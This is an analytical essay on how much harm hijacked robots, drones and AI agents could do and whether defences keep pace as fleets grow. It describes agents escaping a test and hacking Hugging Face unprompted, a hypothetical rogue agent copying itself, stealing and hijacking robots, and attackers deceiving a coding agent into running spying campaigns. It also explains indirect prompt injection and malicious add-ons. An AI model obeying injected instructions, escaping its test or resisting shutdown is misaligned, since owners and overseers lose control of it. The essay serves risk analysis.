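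In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw gives an attacker within radio range complete control of the robot. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists two four-legged models and two humanoids among those affected. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help, creating a "robot botnet".

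How far such an infection would spread depends on how close together the robots are. Suppose each infected robot infects R others on average. If R is below 1, one initial infection leads to about 1/(1 − R) infected robots in total, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can spread through much of the fleet. R may well be above 1 for robots in a shared warehouse. It is probably below 1 for household robots that rarely leave home, so a Bluetooth flaw alone is unlikely to let an attacker take over robots in a million homes.

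An attack through the maker's servers has no such limit. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a summary by a security intelligence company, describes an undocumented remote access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Outsiders could locate the dogs anywhere in the world and watch through their cameras, and could take full control of those whose owners had not changed the default login. In August 2026 another researcher disclosed flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that, until July, Unitree's servers did not properly check who owned which robot, which gave attackers a way to reach other people's G1s.

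A similar failure affected household robots. The Verge reported in February 2026 that a man wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller and found that DJI's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 others. He could see their camera feeds and floor plans. He reported the problem and did no harm.

At GEEKCon, a security contest in Shanghai, researchers took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it perform physical actions. They also showed that the attack could spread to nearby robots. All of these cases are demonstrations or discoveries. In the much smaller real attack that Recorded Future cites, an intruder took over some Ecovacs robot vacuums and used their speakers to shout obscenities and racial slurs at the owners. The evidence supports the claim that one person could hijack many robots, but there is no comparable record of anyone doing serious physical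 harm that way.

Some attacks on robots need no flaw in the ordinary sense. Recorded Future cites experiments in which researchers changed how AI models handled driving, drone landing and tracking tasks by placing written text in view of a machine's camera, without touching the software. AI agents that work entirely on a computer have the same weakness.

### Redirecting AI agents with hidden instructions

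An AI agent receives its owner's instructions as text, and the web pages, emails and files it works on are also text. The underlying model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the owner's instructions from the rest. An attacker can therefore write an instruction into a web page, perhaps hidden from human readers, and an agent that reads the page may carry it out. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it corresponds to hijacking a machine in place. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password, because the agent is already logged in to the owner's accounts.

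Attackers can also hijack agents through add-ons, which give an agent new abilities. A web page affects an agent only while the agent is working on that page, but an add-on can supply hostile instructions or code every time the agent uses it. In both cases, one piece of text can reach every agent that loads the page or add-on.

Developers measure the danger by attacking their own agents. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that such attacks on its agent for the Chrome browser succeeded in 23.6% of tests without special defences and 11.2% with them. That November it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better defences. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% is only a rough measure of progress, and both figures predate the current generation of models.

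An average success rate of 1% can also hide whether losses are independent or shared. If every attack has a 1% chance against each agent, a page read by a million agents would redirect about 10,000 of them. If instead 99 attacks out of 100 always fail and the last one always works, an attacker who finds that one can redirect all million. A public contest in 2025 suggests that the second possibility deserves attention. Zou and colleagues, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, analysed 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI models, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. But the successful attacks often worked on other models and tasks too, and with 10 to 100 tries an attacker could make most of the agents break their rules.

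Counts of agents at risk are easier to find than counts of hijacked ones. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in early 2026. At the end of January, the internet-scanning company Censys found more than 21,000 copies that anyone on the internet could reach, though a reachable copy may still require a login. A few days later, the security company Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public store (12%) were malicious. Estimating the number of hijacked agents from that figure would require knowing how many people installed each malicious add-on.

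In Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents*, Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, expects agents to become hackers' main target, especially inside companies, where most agents work and often have access to everything. Bugcrowd sells security testing, so he has an interest in the matter. According to the same article, in many recent incidents with AI labs' agents, the agents acted in unintended ways without having been hacked.

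### Whether central patching makes connected fleets safer

A good argument for connected fleets is that the maker can repair every machine through the same connection an attacker would use, perhaps overnight. When each owner has to update their own machines, a known flaw may stay open for years, as it did at many organisations with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Mirai. In late November 2016, a new version attacked home routers through the system that internet providers use to manage and update them, causing an outage at Deutsche Telekom. The attack pushed Mirai to its peak of 600,000 infected devices. But Deutsche Telekom could also send out updates automatically, so it fixed its routers quickly with little effort from customers. Irish and British networks had suddenly joined the list of the worst affected, but they dropped back by 10 December,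 two weeks after the attack began. DJI likewise fixed the flaw in its vacuum service within days, and owners did not have to do anything.

Unitree's humanoid is a less encouraging case. The company was able to fix the ownership check for every customer at once in July 2026, because the fault was on its servers. Fixing the flaws in the robot's software meant installing a new version on each robot, and at the end of August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed them.

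A patch also has to arrive before an attack to prevent it. Mirai infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes, so a patch that took a day to arrive would have been too late for tens of thousands of them. A late patch can still help clean up, as it did in Germany, but an attacker who needs the machines for only an hour would already have used them. The manufacturer may also not want to patch. In the XCPE case, the manufacturer itself hijacked the machines through its ability to install software remotely.

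An attacker can also seize a central update channel, which is how the robots turn hostile in Vermeer and colleagues' scenario. The channel is worth having if it prevents more hijackings than it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of a million machines has a 1% chance each year of a flaw that would open all of them, for an average of 10,000 machines hijacked a year. If patches sent through the channel arrive in time in nine cases out of ten, the average falls to 1,000. A 0.05% yearly chance that someone seizes the channel adds 500, for a total of 1,500. The channel would do more harm than good only if the yearly chance of someone seizing it were above 0.9%.

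Central patching by a competent and honest maker probably reduces the average loss by a lot, but a third of the remaining expected loss in the well-run fleet comes from the update channel. Cheap TV boxes and cameras are in the worst position, since attackers can reach them and often nobody repairs them.

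## How much harm diverted systems do in hostile hands

Hijackers have so far used other people's machines mostly to flood websites, commit advertising fraud and rent out internet connections. That record gives little idea of what a violent holder could do with a drone, a robot or a capable AI agent. Harm per unit counts all the damage that such a system does, while added harm usually counts only part of it:

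added harm = harm with the diverted system − harm with the best alternative the same actor could get

If a gang kills nine people with a stolen military drone and would otherwise have killed eight with a car bomb, the harm is nine deaths but the added harm is one. Researchers can count the deaths from the drone attack, but they have to guess how many people the gang would have killed without the drone.

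### Three ways harm can grow with numbers

The figures in these examples are invented. Harm may grow in proportion to the number of units. If each stolen AI account lets a fraudster take $2,000 from victims, 100 accounts bring in $200,000 and 1,000 bring in $2 million. Total harm can then be estimated by multiplying the number of units by the average harm per unit.

Harm may instead stay low until the number of units passes a threshold. Suppose a power grid can absorb a sudden rise in demand of 3,000 megawatts, and a hijacker controls driverless electric cars that each draw 10 kilowatts while charging. If 200,000 plugged-in cars start charging at once, demand rises by 2,000 megawatts, which the grid can absorb. With 400,000 cars, it rises by 4,000 megawatts, and the operator has to cut off customers. An average harm per car would be misleading in both cases. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025),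 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a similar attack, in which hacked thermostats switch on and off every few minutes and the surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace.

Rare disasters can also account for nearly all the harm. Suppose that 1,000 hostile units get past the defences each year, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the chance of a disaster in any one year is 1%. There is an 82% chance that twenty years will pass without one, in which case an estimate based on deaths in those years would be zero. With ten times as many units, the expected toll rises to 1,000 deaths a year and the yearly chance of a disaster to almost 10%. The expected toll grows in proportion to the number of units, as it does for fraud.

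### What the sizes of terrorist attacks imply for averages

Terrorist attacks fit the pattern of rare disasters fairly well. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 attacks since 1968 that each killed at least one person. The attacks killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation of 31.58. The deadliest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749.

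From about 12 deaths upwards, attack sizes follow a power law, with the frequency of attacks that kill x people proportional to x^−2.38. The share of attacks that kill at least x people then falls as x^−1.38, so attacks with at least 200 deaths are about 1/24 as common as attacks with at least 20. To illustrate how slow this decline is, Clauset and colleagues imagine that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now. One American would then be as tall as the Empire State Building.

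The fitted curve implies that, among attacks with 12 or more deaths, the deadliest 1 in 24 cause about 40% of the deaths. The New York attack accounts for 7% of all deaths in the data and 83% of the variance. Without it, the average would drop only to 4.05, but the standard deviation would drop from 31.58 to about 13. An average from a few dozen attacks is therefore unreliable, and is more likely too low than too high, because most small samples contain no very large attack.

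Forecasts of the largest attacks are also very uncertain. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) estimates an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as 11 September in the period since 1968, even though that attack killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) argues that history is a poor guide to rare human acts. A forecaster in 1864 who relied on past data would have expected no US president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

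### Russell's argument about pilots and numbers

A group with 20 pilots can fly 20 remotely piloted drones at once. The same pilots may fly hundreds over a day, so a shortage of pilots limits the size of a single attack more than the total number of flights. As Russell argues, autonomous weapons would remove this limit. He thinks that large enough numbers of them would amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

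He points out that corporate events already routinely include displays of more than 3,000 centrally controlled drones, which follow set routes and do not look for anything. When he wrote, a drone that could find its own targets had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the processor and battery. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink it to a few centimetres, so that a million would fit in a standard shipping container.

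A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million weapons would fit if each took up no more space than a cube with four-centimetre sides. If the weapons were 50 centimetres across and 20 high, the container would hold only about 1,300. Russell's forecast of millions of casualties therefore depends on the weapons being very small as well as autonomous. His more basic point holds even for the larger weapons, because few armed groups could find 1,300 pilots.

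Even without pilots, an attack is limited by the need for people to arm each drone, charge it and bring it within range. If a two-person team needs ten minutes per drone, it would have to work around the clock for a week to prepare 1,000. A larger team would be faster but harder to keep secret.

### RAND's threat table and port scenario

Vermeer and colleagues sort the threats from hijacked robots by who hijacks the robots. They assume the hijackers have artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

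| Actor | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalk or threaten leaders, key staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency that combines people, AI and robots | General war that combines people, AI and robots |
| Organised groups | Stalk or threaten opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
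| Individuals | Stalk people and their families, extort money | Single or occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The table lists possibilities without their probabilities, so it can't provide a figure for harm per unit. It does imply that the same hijacked robot is more dangerous when the actor controlling it can also control many others.

In one hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, hijacked machines carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area, while others block the highways and railways. About a million people live or work nearby, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Much of this harm occurs only if enough machines take part, because firefighters can deal with a few burning tanks and an ambulance can go around one blocked road.

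The attackers would also need explosives, which they would not get by hijacking robots. If 200 tanks needed 50 kilograms each (invented figures), the attackers would have to obtain ten tonnes, more than four times what the Oklahoma City truck bomb held, and load it onto the machines unnoticed. Using the vehicles only to block roads and railways would be much easier but much less deadly.

### The claim that one agent could be enough

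The RAND table lists no catastrophe that an individual could cause, but Hendrycks and colleagues think humanity could lose control of AI if just one person released a capable agent without safeguards. They describe an agent that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals to fund itself, and hacks humanoid robots so that it can act in the physical world. The robots then make and spread biological weapons, leaving humanity too weak to respond.

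That sequence needs at least six premises.

1. Someone obtains a sufficiently capable agent and removes its safeguards, or finds one without any.
2. The agent gets computers and money, and keeps them when their owners try to shut it out.
3. It works towards its goal for weeks or months without people to correct its mistakes.
4. It can hijack enough robots, and they are dexterous enough for laboratory work.
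5. The robots can get the materials, and the weapon works as planned.
6. Defenders, who have capable agents of their own, fail to stop it at any stage.

If each premise had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all of them hold would be about 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%, so fairly small disagreements about each premise can produce very different conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues add that this is only one simplified plan and that others might be faster or rely less on robots, so disproving the fourth premise would not refute the broader claim. They concede that ChaosGPT, an early agent told to cause harm, achieved nothing.

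The claim also covers cases without diversion, because the person could release a model he had lawfully downloaded. Theft matters only if the agent has to be better than any downloadable model.

### Drone attacks in Mexico and Colombia

Criminals in Mexico have used armed drones for years. The defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to *Illicit Innovation*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. A different source, CTC Sentinel (2026), reports at least 54 drone strikes by armed groups from January to August 2026, about the same pace as in 2025.

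These numbers are not evidence that attacks have fallen since 2023, because the 2026 count comes from ACLED, which records political violence mainly from news and other public reports, and these miss many attacks in remote areas. In Colombia, where both kinds of count exist for 2025, the defence ministry recorded 333 attacks and ACLED only 149, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026).

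The best figures on deaths come from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Its researchers identified 221 armed drone incidents in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Only 27 of them were lethal, killing 77 people in total. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) wrongly describes all 221 as lethal. Its total of more than 1,000 attacks since 2020 is plausible, because the ministry alone had counted 605 by mid-2023, but it combines several sources and may count some attacks more than once.

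Kempkey and colleagues calculate the expected harm from terrorism by multiplying attempt rate, success rate and severity. In NCITE's data, there were about 44 attacks a year, 12% of them killed someone, and those deadly attacks killed an average of 2.9 people each. That gives about 15 deaths a year, or 0.35 per attack. If each of the 1,000 effective hostile units in the invented example at the start made one such attack, about 350 people would die. The true average per attack is probably lower, because journalists are more likely to report attacks that kill people.

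Deaths per attack can also differ from deaths per drone, because a drone that drops a bomb can fly home and attack again, and a single attack may involve several drones. In March 2024 the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 recorded attacks within 72 hours.

The lack of a mass-casualty attack in these data is only weakly reassuring. If deadly drone attacks varied in size as much as the terrorist attacks that Clauset and colleagues studied, a sample of 27 would include one with 120 or more deaths only about 7% of the time. Colombia shows how much one incident can matter. ACLED attributed at least 11 deaths to drones there in the first five months of 2025, according to CSIS. That August, 13 police officers died when an armed group brought down their helicopter. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper by the UN's mine action service (UNMAS), says that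 an explosive drone or a minefield may have been responsible.

The same paper attributes to drones a rise in Colombian military casualties from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. Drones can't have caused the 2023 casualties, because the ministry recorded no drone attacks that year. The numbers probably include casualties from other weapons, so they can't be used to calculate harm per drone.

In both countries, the armed groups mostly bought commercial drones and adapted them. The drones seem to have added few deaths compared with other weapons. Mexico had around 30,000 murders a year for most of the period that NCITE covered, so drones accounted for roughly one in 2,000. The army still encountered far more roadside bombs than bombs from drones, according to ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed*. In 2025 one explosive device in Michoacán killed eight soldiers,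 and in August 2026 a car bomb with 200 kilograms of explosives injured 11 people and damaged more than 60 homes, according to the Associated Press' *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026). The drones in Colombia carry up to 5 kilograms, according to UNMAS, so it would take at least 40 flights to deliver as much explosive as that car bomb.

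Death counts leave out much of the harm these groups do with drones. A gang can drive people out of a village by bombing it without sending anyone near. CSIS reports that about 600 residents of Nuevo Caracol, in the state of Guerrero, fled in 2023 amid constant drone attacks. A roadside bomb would not easily have done that, so drones probably add more to the gangs' power to displace people than to the number they kill.

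Attacks by a government's forces can be far deadlier. In Haiti, security forces' drones killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited in Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. That is almost nine deaths per operation, 25 times the Mexican average of 0.35 per attack. An operation may involve several drones, so the difference per drone is probably smaller. Still, the Haitian figures show that small drones can kill more people than the Mexican average suggests when their operators have better munitions and intend to kill.

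### Ukraine's strike on Russian airbases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones that it had hidden in lorries and driven close to their targets. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft and put the damage at $7 billion, or about $60 million per drone. American officials told Reuters that the strike hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. If the damage was proportional to the number of aircraft hit, it would be closer to $30 million per drone on the American count. CSIS writes that the drones destroyed "tens" of strategic bombers, which is more than the American estimate.

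The 117 drones were Ukraine's own, built by Ukrainian firms and not diverted, but they show how much a concentrated attack can achieve. If Ukraine had sent them one at a time over several months, Russia could have moved or sheltered its bombers after the first few hits. Surprise contributed as much as numbers did. The choice of target also helped, since bombers parked in the open are expensive and easy to damage.

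In 2019, an attack on Saudi oil plants temporarily cut the country's oil output by about half. The Saudi government counted 25 drones and cruise missiles. *Democratizing Harm* (Kreps, 2021) attributes the attack to Iran. This attack, too, did far more damage per weapon than the cartels' drones do, and it used a state's weapons and a state's knowledge of the target.

The Ukrainian strike partly supports Russell's argument. It took 117 operators to fly 117 drones. Few criminal or terrorist groups could find that many, and autonomous drones would have removed the need for them. But preparing the strike took a year and a half, according to Ukraine's security service. Someone who stole 117 autonomous drones would still have to smuggle them close to a valuable target, arm them and launch them before anyone found them.

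### Hacking campaigns run largely by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes works for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. If staff time had been the main limit, the group could have run five to ten times as many campaigns with the same people. But the agent sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

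Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demanded ransoms, some above $500,000. Even if all 17 had paid $500,000, the total of $8.5 million would be less than a thousandth of the damage from the NotPetya worm. The harm in both campaigns seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the number of targets, with no sign of a threshold.

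It is harder to say whether these agents were diverted. The spies tricked the model by posing as a security firm running authorised tests. They probably also hid their identity to get accounts, because Anthropic does not offer its services in China. If so, the accounts count as diverted. The extortionist may have been an ordinary customer who misused his own account, and the estimate leaves such customers out.

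The added harm probably differed too. The Chinese state already employs skilled hackers, and the spies relied mainly on hacking tools that anyone can get, so the agent mostly saved them labour. A lone criminal may have gained much more, because he could do work that would otherwise have required a team.

Neither case comes close to the sequence Hendrycks and colleagues describe. People chose the targets, and the agents' mistakes were a problem even over short campaigns, which counts against the third premise as things stood in 2025, though that evidence is getting old. The agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face did so without being told to, which lends some support to the second premise. They did not have to keep their access against determined opposition for weeks, and neither event involved robots or biological weapons.

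### When buying and downloading are good enough

A serious objection to worrying about diversion is that hostile groups can buy drones and download AI models, so stealing them adds little. The cartels' experience supports this objection, and it fits earlier conflicts too. Kreps cites a count of 440 armed drone attacks by non-state groups, nearly all between August 2016 and March 2020, and notes that cheap commercial technology made such weapons accessible.

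A shortage of drones does not seem to limit cartel attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that US officials tracked tens of thousands of drone flights near the Mexican border in 2025. NCITE researcher Austin Doctor inferred that thousands of individual drones made those flights, and said that buying drones is less restricted than buying guns. Public counts of armed drone attacks in Mexico range from dozens to a few hundred a year. If the cartels already have thousands of drones and seldom use them to drop bombs, a thousand stolen ones would hardly change the number of attacks.

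The objection is largely right for small commercial drones, and each stolen one adds almost no harm. It is also right for AI agents used in fraud and routine hacking, where a downloaded model works well enough, but it fails in several other cases.

One is explosives. CSIS reports that Mexican groups generally prefer to arm their drones with military explosives such as hand grenades, which shops do not sell. The drone in such an attack is bought, but the grenade has probably leaked from an army or police force. Home-made bombs are a worse substitute. UNMAS found that they are sometimes too heavy for the drone and fall by accident. A complete military drone would add even more. The commercial drones that UNMAS describes have a range of 4 to 8 kilometres, whereas a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine, carries around 50 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres.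 A car can carry a bigger bomb than a Shahed, but it has to get past checkpoints.

Military drones are also harder to jam than ordinary commercial ones. Jammers can cut an ordinary drone's radio link, and one member of a Sinaloa Cartel faction has posed with a jammer that costs about $100,000, according to CSIS. A stolen military drone that finds its target without a radio link would still get through. Kreps writes that groups can buy commercial AI, but to get AI that only armies have, they must steal it or have a relationship with a producer.

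This advantage may not last. According to Small Wars Journal, the Jalisco cartel has already experimented with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. Russell also expects targeting software to spread whatever governments do. Once groups can download it, a stolen military drone will be worth less to them.

In hacking, the objection fails for a stolen frontier model during the months before an open-weight model catches up. Those months may give the thief enough time to do most of the damage.

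Hijacking a machine has the most advantage over buying one when the machine already works inside a guarded place. A buyer would have to get a humanoid robot into a refinery, a hospital or a minister's home, while a hijacker can take over one that the guards let in every day. Hijacking also makes it easier to obtain machines in large numbers. Buying 10,000 drones at $1,000 each would cost $10 million and might attract attention, while a flaw in the maker's server could give an attacker control of as many at almost no cost. There is still no record of serious physical harm from such a takeover, so nobody can calculate harm per unit from past cases.

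## Whether defences grow with the number of deployed systems

If thieves and hackers take 0.1% of a fleet, the machines left with their lawful holders outnumber the diverted ones by about a thousand to one, whether the fleet has ten thousand units or ten billion. This is probably the best argument for optimism about very large fleets. The number of diverted machines grows with the fleet, but so does the number that could stop them, and the share that gets past the defences need not rise.

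### What the loyal-majority argument assumes

The argument that defences grow with the number of deployed systems works only if loyal machines can defend, are present where the attackers strike, act in time, and cost no more to use than the attack does.

Most machines can't defend anything. A robot vacuum can't catch a drone, and a driverless taxi could at most block a road. Suppose thieves hold 10,000 units from a fleet of 10 million, and 1% of the remaining units can defend against them. The fleet then has about 100,000 defenders, which outnumber the stolen units by ten to one instead of a thousand to one. AI agents are more flexible, because an agent that writes code can also search for security flaws, but its owner has to pay for the search and give up the agent's other work.

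The thousand-to-one ratio is also only an average. In a mass hijacking, an attacker exploiting a shared flaw might take 60% of the fleet in a day, and the hijacked machines would then outnumber the rest three to two. The defenders would have to be machines without that flaw.

### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano (2019) discusses a more abstract version of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines a future in which some capable AIs pursue goals that people do not share. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Money is an example, because its owner can decide later what to do with it. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99.9% of the resources should end up with roughly 99.9%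 of the influence.

The name comes from game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano himself has doubts about the assumption, and he told readers that he meant it to be adopted for the sake of argument. He was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would increase the unaligned share. Wei Dai, a reader, objected that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that deferred to them would repeat their mistakes. Christiano answered that people could have their AIs gather flexible influence for them without first working out every long-term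 goal.

The assumption has a more basic limitation for diverted weapons. It concerns shares of influence, but an attacker may only want to destroy something. If a gang burns down a refinery with 100 stolen drones, the owners of the other 99,900 drones could copy the strategy and burn something that belongs to the gang, but this would not save the refinery. These owners could therefore keep 99.9% of the influence even if many people died.

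### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attack and defence

Asking how an attacker's prospects change as both sides get more weapons is a better test of the loyal-majority argument. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success can mean the probability of winning, the number of soldiers who break through, or the number of missiles that hit. They increase A and D while keeping the ratio between them fixed. Growth favours the attacker if F rises and the defender if F falls.

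In their model of an invasion, the defender does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates his troops at a few points, but each point has room for a limited number. Suppose the border has ten points, each with room for 1,000 attackers, and each defender stops two attackers at his point. The table shows what happens when the two armies are the same size.

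| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

Growth helps the attacker at first, because the defender's line is thin and the attacker can send more troops through the gaps. It later helps the defender, because the line fills up and the attacker can't send more than 1,000 troops to any one point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

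They find the same pattern for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have A × (N − D) / N flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100.

This model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that each extra hour of searching finds as many flaws as the last, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Relaxing the first assumption helps the defender. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the attacker will find fewer that the defender has missed.

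The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point fully, the attacker can exploit gaps before then, and success at any one point makes the whole attack succeed. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the ship fires one at each missile, on average 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. Increasing missiles and interceptors in the same proportion therefore keeps favouring the attacker, although firing a second interceptor at each missile would cut the 20 to 4.

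Drone swarms are harder to classify. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate with one another and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the airspace in a way that missiles can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they mention that a race to build larger swarms could end with billions of drones in each. Attackers might have the advantage for much of that race.

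### When both sides come from the same fleet

The armies in the table are equal in size, but with a diverted share of 0.1% the defenders start with 999 machines for every hostile one. This ratio stays the same as the fleet grows, so the model applies directly.

Suppose there are 999 loyal machines for each attacker, all able to defend and spread evenly over N points, and each stops two attackers. If A attackers strike one point together, they meet 999 × A / N defenders, who can stop 1,998 × A / N of them. With fewer than 1,998 points, the defenders stop every attacker, however large the fleet. With 10,000 points, 100 attackers meet about 10 defenders and about 80 get through. In a fleet ten times as large, 1,000 attackers meet about 100 defenders and about 800 get through.

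The loyal majority catches up only when there are too many attackers to fit around one point. If at most 1,000 can attack a point at once, the defenders can stop them all once they have 500 machines at each of the 10,000 points, which requires a fleet of about 5 million. Nobody knows the limit for small drones, which can approach from every side and from above. If it is much higher than 1,000, fleet growth will favour the attackers for much longer.

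The same 999-to-1 ratio helps defenders far more against software flaws, because fixing a flaw protects every copy of the program, while a drone guarding one refinery doesn't protect any others. If there are 10,000 flaws and both sides make equal effort, the attacker can know of as many as 2,500 that the defender has missed. If the defender makes 999 times as much effort, that number never exceeds about 2.5.

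### How much of a fleet it takes to guard a thousand sites

A simpler calculation shows how much the location of defenders matters. Suppose an attacker can send all his machines to any one of L sites, defenders can't move between sites in time, and it takes one defender to stop one attacker. Every site then needs as many defenders as the attacker has machines, and the share of the fleet tied up in defence is

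share of fleet needed for defence = L × effective hostile share

The effective hostile share is the number of working machines that one attacker can use at the same time, divided by the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 10 million, a share of 0.001% gives the attacker 100 machines. Guarding 1,000 sites then takes 100,000 defenders, 100 at each site, or 1% of the fleet. At a share of 0.1%, the attacker has 10,000 machines, and guarding the same sites would take the whole fleet. In the invented example at the start, which has 1,000 effective hostile units in a fleet of 10 million, it would take 10% of the fleet, provided that one person controls all 1,000.

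Fleet size cancels out of the formula, so a fleet of 10 billion would need the same percentages. Growth neither helps nor hurts the defender as long as the number of sites and the hostile share stay the same. The thousand-to-one majority is just enough to match the attacker at a thousand sites, leaving no systems for other work.

Mobile defenders can greatly reduce the share of the fleet needed for defence if they have enough warning. Suppose the 1,000 sites are spread evenly over 600,000 square kilometres, about the area of Ukraine, and the defenders are interceptor drones that fly at 300 kilometres an hour. With ten minutes' warning, a drone can reach any site within 50 kilometres, and about 92 bases would cover the whole country. At a hostile share of 0.1%, the defence then needs 9.2% of the fleet instead of all of it. With twenty minutes' warning, 23 bases are enough and the defence needs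 2.3% of the fleet. With two minutes' warning, a drone can fly only 10 kilometres, so covering the country would take over 2,000 bases, and putting defenders at every site would take fewer defenders.

If each defender can stop several attackers, proportionally fewer defenders are needed. If each stops ten, the 9.2% requirement falls to 0.92%. Unreliable defenders raise the requirement. If an interceptor hits 80% of the time, a 99% chance of stopping a drone takes three interceptors, which triples the requirement.

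### Interception rates in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best place to see whether defences can keep up with a growing number of drones. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the country's interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026. The share that got through fell by about half, so Russia would have had to launch almost twice as many weapons to get the same number past the defences. The interception rate had fallen during 2025, and the defence ministry attributed the recovery to new air defence systems and improvements to existing ones.

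Russia then added jet-powered models to its conventional drones, while Ukraine developed interceptor drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). In the week of 22–28 November, Russia launched more than 1,900 long-range drones, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the others, or about 83% overall, so a jet-powered drone was two and a half times as likely to get through. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the number that got through at 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others.

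Ukraine had previously shot down a larger share of jet drones, with The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reporting 84% at the end of September. For ordinary attack drones, УНН's *Україна перехоплює до 99% російських ударних дронів, але ворог готує нову загрозу* (2026) gives an interception rate of 95–99%, higher than the 91% for late November. The 91% figure includes decoys, which may not always be worth shooting down. The same article says Russia planned to make up to 3,000 jet drones a month, but the 1,126 used in one week is equivalent to about 4,800 a month. Either Russia was using up a stockpile or the plan was out of date.

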